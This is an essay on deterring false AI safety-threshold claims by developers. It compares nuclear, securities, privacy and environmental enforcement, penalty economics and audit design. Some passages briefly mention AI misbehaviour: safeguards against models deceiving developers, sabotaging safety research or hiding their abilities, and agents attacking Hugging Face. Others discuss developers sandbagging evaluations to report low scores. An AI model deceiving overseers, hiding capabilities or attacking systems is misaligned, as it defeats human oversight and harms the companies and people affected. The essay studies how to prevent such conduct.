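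In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the coolant there, and it was not designed to do so.

The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, the agency's largest fine up to then, for how it had run the plant and for the inaccurate information. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. It accepted that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC.

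Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor, but no senior executives. In 2007 a jury convicted David Geisen, the plant's design engineering manager, on three of five counts and acquitted the contractor, Rodney Cook. Another jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer, in 2008. Both convicted men received probation and fines of a few thousand dollars. Siemaszko's supporters, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, said he had pressed for the lid to be cleaned and was being made a scapegoat.

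Two tribunals reached different conclusions about what Geisen knew. The judge at his criminal trial had told the jury it could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC had banned him from nuclear work for five years on the ground that he actually knew the statements were false. In 2009 a panel of the NRC's licensing board voted two to one to overturn the ban. It found that the agency's staff had not proved actual knowledge, even though they had to meet a lower standard of proof than the criminal prosecutors.

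The NRC can act against an operator without proving what the operator believed. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.9 requires the information operators give it to be complete and accurate in all material respects, though intent affects how seriously the agency treats a violation. Operators must also tell the agency within two working days when they identify information with significant implications for public safety.

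These rules did not expose the false statements. The NRC had the company's assurances for months and accepted them, and it learned they were false only when the workers began repairs. AI developers' misjudgments may leave no such physical evidence.

### Making an executive sign

Requiring executives to vouch personally for a statement is one way to stop them from pleading ignorance. Congress did this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company must certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also certify that they have told the auditors about any fraud by managers or by others with a significant role in those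 controls.

A second certification carries criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't comply with the law faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if he does so wilfully. An executive who has certified that he set up controls to keep him informed of problems can't easily claim that he didn't know about them. Many companies responded by having divisional managers sign similar statements to their superiors, which created a record of who had vouched for what.

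Prosecutors seldom use the criminal provision. The first chief executive tried under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. A jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005, although former finance chiefs had testified against him. One of them, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to false certification and other charges and received 27 months in prison. Where prosecutors can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually charge ordinary fraud as well, so the certification charge adds little. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more often brings false certification as one civil claim in a larger accounting case.

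Another part of the act doesn't require proof of the executive's state of mind. If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief return a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares, even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in a 2011 settlement, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

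Studies disagree about whether the signatures make accounts more credible. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, which let economists test the effect. Chang, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2006), in *CEO/CFO Swearing by the Numbers*, found that companies whose officers swore rose in market value, and that the gap between buying and selling prices for their shares narrowed, a sign of greater confidence. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no measurable effect on investors.

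There is better evidence that companies changed how they managed their earnings. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act. But they more often changed the business itself to improve the figures, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those figures are true, so certifying them is not an offence. The study can't isolate the effect of certification, because the act also tightened auditing and executives had just watched Enron's leaders face prosecution.

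AI developers could respond in the same way. A company that fears a penalty for misreporting a dangerous score might try less hard to draw out the model's abilities, then truthfully report a low score. An officer's signature would help more if the officer also had to certify how much effort went into the tests, as chief financial officers certify their companies' internal controls.

### False membership of a privacy scheme

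Since 2000, American companies have been able to certify themselves under a series of agreements on personal data from Europe. A company declares to the US Commerce Department that it follows a set of privacy principles, renews the declaration every year and appears on a public list. European courts struck down the first two schemes, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and the Data Privacy Framework replaced them in 2023.

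The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices these declarations under its general ban on deceptive business practices. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A business therefore breaks the law even if it only forgot to renew its certification and left the claim on its website.

Even with such a favourable standard, the FTC brought no Safe Harbor cases for nine years. In 2008 the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the public list, which had 1,597 entries. It found only 348 companies that met even the scheme's basic requirements, and 206 that claimed to be members but weren't. The FTC brought its first cases the next year and had brought 39 by the time the scheme ended. Nearly all were against companies whose membership had lapsed or never existed. In the exceptions, against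 Google, Facebook and Myspace, the FTC alleged that members had broken the scheme's principles.

The imbalance arises because a lawyer can prove a lapsed membership in an afternoon by comparing the company's website with the membership list, but proving that a member mishandles data requires access to its systems. Penalties for false statements about AI could easily produce the same imbalance, with fines for missing documents but few cases about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

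The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can seek civil penalties if the company violates it. In 2022, Twitter paid $150 million for violating a 2011 order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for account security. The complaint also alleged that Twitter had falsely claimed to comply with Privacy Shield. This arrangement usually spares companies a fine for an honest mistake, but also for a first deliberate deception.

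### What the AI laws prohibit

SB 53 contains two bans on false or misleading statements (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has carried out and complied with its own framework. A threshold claim could fall under both bans, because it describes the model's danger and implies that the company assessed the model as promised.

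SB 53's penalty clause is narrower than its ban on false statements, because the clause applies only to large developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue trained a frontier model and lied about the model's catastrophic risks, it would break SB 53 but face no fine under it. The attorney general might still be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

| Law | False statements it covers | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
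|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their framework | Excuses a statement that was both in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same subjects as California | Apparently the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | January 2027 |
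| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same subjects, plus false information in an annual filing | Excuses statements in good faith, as California does | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for the filing | Attorney general; a state agency for the filing | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information | Intentional or negligent | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |

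The California legislature weakened the clause shortly before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. These changes added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They made a false statement harder to detect and prove. Whether $1 million is enough to deter a company of this size depends on how much it would gain from a false statement and how likely it is to be caught.

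New York similarly cut both of its maximum penalties by 90% in a 2026 amendment, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the amendment also appears to have made violations easier to prove. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only false statements a developer made knowingly, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements without that condition.

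The Illinois ban on false statements takes effect a year before the state's audit requirement, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law firm Clark Hill describes the smaller daily penalty, which applies to the disclosure statement that large developers must renew each year. That statement covers matters such as the company's identity and ownership, which an official can check much more easily than a judgment about biological weapons.

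All three states leave enforcement of the ban to the attorney general. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California's act has no express bar, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but only the state's attorney general can recover the civil penalty. If an attorney general has other priorities, or too few staff who understand model evaluations, nobody else can seek the penalty.

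The European clause covers what a company tells the regulator in response to a request. A false claim in a blog post would not violate it, although the company might breach other duties under the AI Act. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August and appears not to have used it yet. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply.

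A merger case from before the AI Act suggests how the Commission might apply a negligence standard. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. This resembled a threshold claim, in that a company told a regulator what its technology could not do. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known it. Facebook said the errors in its filings were unintentional, but the Commission found that it had been at least negligent and fined it €110 million in 2017.

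### The first complaint under SB 53

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) said that the model did not reach High for AI self-improvement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

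OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. According to the safety report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

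The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

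The good-faith exception covers the accusation that OpenAI made a false statement, but not the accusation that it broke its own framework. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI would have broken it, however sincere its own reading. OpenAI could still escape liability for saying that it had complied, if its own reading was honest and reasonable.

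OpenAI has a fair argument for good faith, because it published its interpretation with the model and critics could challenge it within days. Its argument for reasonableness is weaker. A company that writes its own rule and then finds it ambiguous when a product is ready has resolved a doubt in its own favour, and the Davis-Besse case shows how persuasive a convenient reading of the evidence can be inside a company. SB 53 would have let OpenAI change the rule openly if it published any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

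The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no penalty under SB 53. The law also proved too narrow to cover the year's most prominent incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). When the state sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the title page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than SB 53.

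### Does good faith excuse a biased judgment?

SB 53's exception covers a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith depends on what the people responsible believed, and reasonableness depends on their grounds for believing it. A sincere but careless developer fails the reasonableness condition, so the clause works much like a negligence standard. California courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, but SB 53 does not assign the burden of proof and no published ruling has settled the question.

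Suppose a developer runs four biology tests on a model. Three scores fall below its threshold and the fourth is above it. The team studies the fourth test, finds a flaw in the grading and throws out the result. Nobody looks for the same flaw in the other three, although the same people graded them in the same way. The developer announces that the model has not crossed the threshold, and everyone who approved the announcement believes it.

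Under the statute's wording, this developer should lose. It acted in good faith, but a reasonable tester who found the flaw in one test would have checked all four. Its lawyers would still have a decent case. They would argue that the flaw was real and that there is no accepted standard for how to grade such tests or when to repeat them. They could call an expert from another AI company to testify that everyone in the industry works this way.

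Common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. The owners pointed out that few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Radios, however, were cheap and obviously useful. A judge will find it much harder to decide that an entire industry is testing for biological risk in the wrong way, so the exception will probably protect many biased judgments that its wording does not cover.

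The most useful evidence against the developer would be that it departed from its own plan. If it had written down before testing that a single score above the threshold would count as crossing it, the attorney general could show that the developer changed the rule after seeing the result. An email from a grader asking why nobody was rechecking the other three tests would also help. Without such records, the case would depend on experts who disagree about method, and the developer would have a good chance of winning.

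Removing the exception would catch more biased judgments, but it would also expose developers to fines for honest errors in a young science. Their lawyers would respond by making every voluntary statement as vague as possible. The NRC's approach is more promising. A state could require developers to correct a materially false safety statement within days of discovering the error, regardless of fault, and reserve fines for those who were careless or dishonest. SB 53 has no general duty to correct, so a developer that made an honest mistake in March and discovered it in April could argue that the exception still protects the statement on its website.

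The legislature could also say what reasonable testing involves. It could presume that a developer acted reasonably if the developer set the trigger result in advance, kept the raw outputs and disclosed any serious internal dissent. A developer that skipped these steps would have to justify its judgment. Some companies would treat the list as a formality, but the developer with four biology tests would have had to disclose the discarded score, and readers could have asked about the other three.

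## How large a penalty must be, and when to reduce it for owning up

The usual method for working out how large a fine must be to deter careless or dishonest safety claims comes from an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974) argues in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

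For a company that cares only about its average outcome, the condition is short. Let G be what the company gains from a false statement, p the detection probability (the chance that somebody discovers the falsehood and proves it) and F the penalty. Lying loses money on average if

p × F > G

so the penalty must exceed G divided by p.

A developer that falsely denies crossing a threshold saves what an honest admission would have cost it. Suppose that adding safeguards to a dangerous model would cost $10 million a month in computing power, staff and sales lost to the delay, and that the model stays on sale for ten months before a successor replaces it. The lie is then worth $100 million. If outsiders have a 25 per cent chance of discovering it, and the government then has a 40 per cent chance of proving its case, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of being penalised. The penalty must therefore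 be more than $1 billion to deter the lie.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true detection probability for threshold claims, though the required penalty depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion, and at 50 per cent $200 million would be enough. Slow courts also raise the required penalty. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year treats a fine five years away as worth 62 per cent of its face value, so the $1 billion penalty would have to rise to about $1.6 billion.

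The law need not impose the whole penalty, because F includes everything the company loses by being caught, such as customers and damages in lawsuits. Many companies would also tell the truth even when lying would leave them better off, because their staff would refuse to lie. The formula gives the penalty needed to keep a company honest if it considers only its expected gains and losses.

### How the current maximums compare

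SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If the state has a 10 per cent chance of catching a lie, that fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company. Even if the state caught every liar, one maximum fine would equal 1 per cent of the gain in the example.

| Rule | Maximum penalty in the example | Average cost of lying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million |
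| $1 million for each of four statements | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| $1 million a day for ten months | About $300 million | $30 million |
| Twice the gain | $200 million | $20 million |
| 3 per cent of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $30 million |
| 3 per cent of a $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million |

Only the last of these rules makes a $100 million lie unprofitable.

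SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. A developer might make the same claim in a system card, a summary for the state, a blog post and an interview, which could count as one violation or four. Counting each communication separately can turn a small fine into an enormous one. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge treated the misleading brochures and instruction sheets that Johnson & Johnson circulated as roughly 275,000 separate violations. At $1,250 each, the penalty was $344 million, which an appeals court cut to $302 million in 2022. At up to $1 million per violation, the same method would give absurd totals, so a judge applying SB 53 would probably count fewer violations or charge far less than the maximum for each. A legislature that wants a predictable penalty should define what counts as one violation.

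Fines based on turnover, like those in the EU AI Act, grow with the company's size but not with what it gains by lying. A 3 per cent maximum deters the $100 million lie only if the company's turnover is above $33 billion. A smaller developer trying to catch up with its rivals could gain just as much from lying and face a much smaller fine. Actual fines can also be well below the maximum, as when the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million over its WhatsApp filing.

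American federal criminal law allows courts to fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the offence. Even the maximum fine deters only when the chance of detection is above 50 per cent.

### Why not just raise the fine?

Becker's model awkwardly implies that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the government can save money by catching very few of them and imposing ruinous fines on those it catches. This is because police, investigators and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker thinks this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them.

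Becker acknowledges that this approach has limits. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, which lowers the chance of conviction. Attitudes to risk also matter. A 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion and a 50 per cent chance of losing $200 million have the same average cost, but someone who enjoys a gamble will fear the second more. Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, in which offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. Burglars are a poor guide to technology companies, but the founders of a company racing its competitors on borrowed money may be similarly drawn to risk. A company also can't pay more than it has. Both are reasons to spend on detection, through audits for example, before raising the fine further.

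Other sanctions can reduce the fine needed. If a regulator can stop sales of a model until the safeguards are in place, the developer of a more valuable model loses more, and nobody has to estimate the gain. Suppose the model in the example earns $50 million a month and the regulator halts sales for three months. That adds $150 million to what the developer loses if caught, so the necessary fine falls from $1 billion to $850 million. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But a halt also hurts customers who have built products on the model, so a regulator may hesitate to order one.

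A personal ban can deter with a smaller penalty than a company fine, because an executive who approves a false statement keeps only a little of what the company gains. Suppose an executive earns $3 million a year and will receive a $1 million bonus for launching on time. A five-year ban from the industry could cost her $15 million in pay. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, her expected loss is $1.5 million, which is more than the bonus. The difficulty is banning the right person, as the overturned ban on Davis-Besse's engineering manager showed.

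### The price of a confession

So far the company could either admit the crossing at the start or lie and hope not to be caught. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds a third option, confessing afterwards. A violator will report itself if the reduced penalty is no larger than the penalty it would face on average by keeping quiet.

Suppose a factory has saved $100 million by dumping its waste, in a country where the fine is $1.2 billion and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. If it stays silent, it will pay $120 million on average. If the government charges $115 million to anyone who confesses, the factory should confess. It still ends up $15 million worse off than if it had obeyed the law, so the discount doesn't make dumping attractive.

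Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The government doesn't have to catch violators who report themselves, and those violators face a certain punishment instead of an uncertain one. If an agency investigates one in ten of 100 companies, at $3 million per investigation, it spends $30 million. If 20 of the companies confess, it can investigate eight of the other 80 for $24 million and keep the odds of investigation at one in ten.

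Confessing to a false threshold claim is harder, because it also commits the developer to the safeguards it has been avoiding. In the earlier example of a model on sale for ten months, with the fine at $1.2 billion, a developer considering confessing after four months has saved $40 million and would have to spend $60 million on safeguards for the remaining six. Staying silent would still cost it $120 million on average, so it will confess only if the reduced penalty is no more than $60 million. But the penalty must also be more than $40 million, or a developer could plan from the start to lie for four months and then confess at a profit.

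That range disappears if detection is weak. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, staying silent costs the developer $60 million on average, the same as the remaining safeguards, so it has no financial reason to confess even if the regulator waives the entire penalty. Under California's $1 million maximum, staying silent costs only about $100,000, so even total amnesty would give a developer no financial reason to confess.

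### The Environmental Protection Agency's discount

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a discount of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, the agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations, and gives a loose assurance that it will not recommend prosecution. The company must have found the violation through its own audits or compliance system, not through monitoring the law already required. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, before a regulator would probably have found it, and usually fix it within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, which corresponds to the $40 million in the example.

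Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to install required pollution controls or had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites, but many confessions were about paperwork. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared the confessed violations with those the EPA found itself and concluded that the typical confession was minor. Companies reported relatively few illegal emissions.

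*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities subject to the Clean Air Act improved both their compliance and their environmental performance after disclosing violations. The study drew on inspection records from 1991 to 2003 and compared these facilities with others that had not disclosed violations. It looked at later inspections and at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks. Regulators meanwhile moved inspections away from the disclosing facilities, and the improvement suggested that this trust was deserved.

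The average combines two groups with different results. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier draft of the study, reported strong evidence of fewer accidental releases at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at those with a history of violations. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they cut inspections only at the facilities with clean records. They did so even though the EPA had never promised fewer inspections and its staff disagreed about what a confession meant. One inspector told the researchers she would be less suspicious of a company that confessed, while another said a facility with one mistake was probably making others.

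The study has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to confess, so some may have been improving already. The facilities report their own toxic releases, so the measure of success is another self-assessment. And inspectors find fewer violations at facilities they inspect less often. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found no significant long-run effect of internal audits on compliance among Michigan manufacturers, though it covered auditing in general rather than confession. It also found that plants with poor records were less likely to audit themselves.

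Companies seem to confess largely because of the threat of inspection. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, found that companies were most likely to confess when they had reason to fear being caught, for instance after a recent inspection. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities were also more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. These findings fit Kaplow and Shavell's theory well. They also suggest that the practice of rewarding confession with fewer inspections is risky, since inspections help prompt confessions. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that companies that handle hazardous waste also received this reward.

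The size of the penalty reduction also matters. Between 1989 and 2003, many American states passed laws to encourage environmental audits. Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity for companies that confessed tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. A company that expects no penalty if it confesses has less reason to prevent violations.

### When a developer finds out late

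Suppose a developer reports in March that its model has not crossed a biology threshold. In July its testers try a better method and find that the model has crossed it. The public badly needs the developer to report this, and a law that treats the admission mainly as proof that the March statement was false will discourage the developer from reporting.

A sensible rule would charge such a developer no more than it saved, which is $40 million in the example. Adding the $60 million for the remaining safeguards, it would pay $100 million in total, the same as if it had known the answer in March. This removes any gain from waiting dishonestly without leaving an honest developer worse off for its mistake. The size of the saving will be disputed, so the regulator could waive even that charge where the records show that the developer tested carefully and ignored no earlier warning. The regulator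 should protect disclosures like Anthropic's report of its filter failure.

The discount should have a deadline, counted from when a test first produces a result above the threshold the company set in advance. If the deadline ran from when the company "determines" that its model has crossed the threshold, the company could extend it by delaying that decision. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a similar period would suit a crossing discovered late. The discount should also end once a regulator or journalist has started asking about the company's claim. Otherwise a developer can stay silent until discovery is nearly certain, then confess and still get the reduced penalty.

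Daily fines give a developer a reason to correct a false statement quickly. But if they run from the day of the statement, a developer that discovers an honest error after 200 days already owes $200 million, at $1 million a day, and may decide to keep quiet. Starting the fines on the day the developer had evidence of the error avoids this.

Some developers might make a habit of late admissions, always finding the dangerous result a few weeks after launch. The EPA refuses its discount to repeat violators, which is fair but may backfire. Without the discount, a developer that has made another false statement will keep quiet, because admitting it means paying $1.2 billion for certain and staying silent carries only a 10 per cent chance of paying the same amount.

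It would be better to keep the discount but stop relying on the developer's own assessments. After a second late admission within, say, two years, outsiders would test the developer's next few models before release, and the developer would have to add safeguards at a lower score. If the extra scrutiny raises the detection probability to 30 per cent, staying silent costs $360 million on average. The regulator can then fine a developer that confesses far more and still expect it to confess. The regulator should also check whether the developer's mistakes all run in the same direction. A developer making honest mistakes will sometimes add safeguards that later tests show it didn't need. If it only ever finds that it was too optimistic, its process is probably biased.

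### Will companies say less?

Large penalties can deter honest companies, as well as dishonest ones, from making safety statements. Suppose a careful developer is 95 per cent sure its model is below the threshold, and would have a 10 per cent chance of being caught if it were wrong. If the law penalises every false statement regardless of fault, and the fine is $1.2 billion, saying the model is below the threshold has an expected cost of $6 million. Unless publishing is worth more than that to the company, its lawyers will advise it to say nothing. A good-faith defence reduces this cost but doesn't remove it, because courts make mistakes and trials are expensive.

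This objection is strong against large penalties for voluntary statements, but much weaker where the law requires the statement and punishes an omission as heavily as a falsehood, because a company then gains nothing by staying silent. Legislators could reserve the billion-dollar penalties for knowing or reckless falsehoods in a short list of required statements, including the threshold claim, and keep smaller penalties for everything else a company chooses to publish. They should also let a developer state its uncertainty. "We think it 95 per cent likely that the model is below the threshold" is true if the evidence supports that probability, even if the model turns out to be above the threshold.

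Companies may also test less thoroughly, which is harder to fix. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a thorough test costing $5 million would reveal this but a cheap one would miss it. The thorough test costs the developer $25 million on average, because it pays $5 million for the test and has a one-in-five chance of having to spend $100 million on safeguards. With the cheap test, there is a one-in-five chance that the developer's claim is false and, if it is, a one-in-ten chance that the government discovers this and proves the developer was careless. If the fine is $1.2 billion, the developer pays $24 million on average. A fine large enough to deter lying is therefore slightly too small to make the developer test thoroughly.

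Pfaff and colleagues point out that companies are also discouraged from looking for their own violations because finding one may make it easier for the regulator to find. A thorough test leaves scores, emails and employees who know the result. Reducing the penalty for companies that confess helps only after a company has decided to look. The law therefore needs to specify the minimum testing effort and penalise a company for falling short of it, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

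## How many claims to audit and how to choose them

The calculations above treated the detection probability as fixed, but a regulator can raise it by auditing more claims. Choosing the claims better, or getting a record of the same facts from someone other than the company, can raise it more for the same money.

With random selection, every record has a known chance of being chosen. The auditor can then estimate how common errors are overall, and a company can't avoid scrutiny by looking respectable, but most of the records chosen will be fine. With risk-based selection, the auditor looks where problems seem likely, such as at a claim that passed by a narrow margin. This finds more problems per visit, but mainly the kinds the auditor already knows about. Audits can also start from complaints by employees, customers or rivals. A complaint can lead the auditor straight to a document that a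 random sample would almost certainly miss, but only if someone has already noticed a problem.

Many agencies combine these methods. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small random sample of tax returns to learn which features are associated with evasion, then scores other returns on those features. Without the random audits, auditors using the scores would keep checking the same kinds of returns where they had found evasion before.

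However the auditor chooses which claims to check, the company shouldn't be able to predict the choice. Suppose a developer has misreported five of its 100 test runs and an auditor has time to check ten. If the developer knows in advance which ten, it can report those accurately, and the auditor will find no false reports. If the auditor draws ten at random after the developer has handed in its results, the chance of finding at least one false report is 42 per cent.

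### Why most people declare their wages

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. It applies the deterrence condition to a taxpayer who chooses how much of her income to declare. If nobody audits her, she keeps the tax on whatever she hid. If the tax office does audit her, it finds everything and charges a penalty rate on the hidden income, which is higher than the normal tax rate and replaces it. Let t be the tax rate, s the penalty rate and p the chance of an audit. She gains on average by hiding income if

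p × s < t

Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent and the penalty rate is 60 per cent. Hiding $10,000 saves a taxpayer $3,000 if she is not audited and costs her an extra $3,000 if she is, so she gains on average whenever the chance of an audit is below 50 per cent. In the model, a cautious taxpayer hides less than a less cautious one, but even she hides something when the chance is below that level.

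Most people declare their wages in full, even though the IRS audits well under 1 per cent of individual returns and the simple model predicts that nearly everyone would cheat at that rate. Honesty is part of the reason. Another is that employers report wages to the IRS, which makes hidden wages far easier to find, whereas the model assumes that every dollar has the same chance of discovery.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how much such reports matter in Denmark, where employers, banks and others report most income directly to the tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that it would audit half of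 the people in their group.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that somebody else had also reported. On income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment, people had hidden around 40 per cent. Past audits and warning letters both led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on the income that employers and banks reported. Auditing more wage earners would therefore have raised almost nothing, because employers' reports had already prevented nearly all evasion on wages. The IRS estimates that from 2014 to 2016 Americans failed to report about 1 per cent of their wages, but 55 per cent of income on which the agency received little or no outside information.

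These figures count only what the authorities could detect or estimate. If a worker and an employer agree to keep cash wages secret, neither record shows the money. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) explains that random audits also miss evasion by the very wealthy, partly because random samples include too few of them and partly because auditors fail to detect sophisticated schemes. The study relied instead on customer lists leaked from offshore financial institutions. Frontier developers are more like these taxpayers than like wage earners, because there are few of them, their affairs are complicated, and a single well-hidden fact may matter more than everything an auditor sees.

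### When more inspections achieve little

In an experiment described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which doubled the inspection rate at 480 of 960 industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Plants that received the extra visits complied only slightly more often than the others.

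This is probably because the regulator was already good at choosing which plants to inspect. It found more extreme polluters through the inspections it chose than through random ones. It chose to inspect half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate comes from a simulation rather than directly from the experiment, but it is consistent with the results of the random inspections.

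Inspectors easily found ordinary violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator took pollution readings at 40 per cent of the plants in the comparison group, and most of these plants exceeded a limit at least once. Figures in Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) imply that the regulator took no action after about 70 per cent of readings more than five times the limit, compared with about 85 per cent of readings within the limit. An extra inspection that finds a moderate violation changes little if no punishment follows. In the Danish audits, by contrast, taxpayers had to pay the tax on any hidden income that was found.

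The Indian regulator also sent some plants letters shortly before the final survey, but these had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. The letters only reminded plants of their legal duties, whereas the Danish letters told people that an audit was likely or certain.

Random checks are still useful. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Gujarat's inspectors at least had years of visits to learn from. An AI regulator starting in 2027 would have almost no record of which developers, tests or teams tend to go wrong, so it should begin with a larger share of random checks and move towards risk-based ones as it learns.

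### Volkswagen passed every official test

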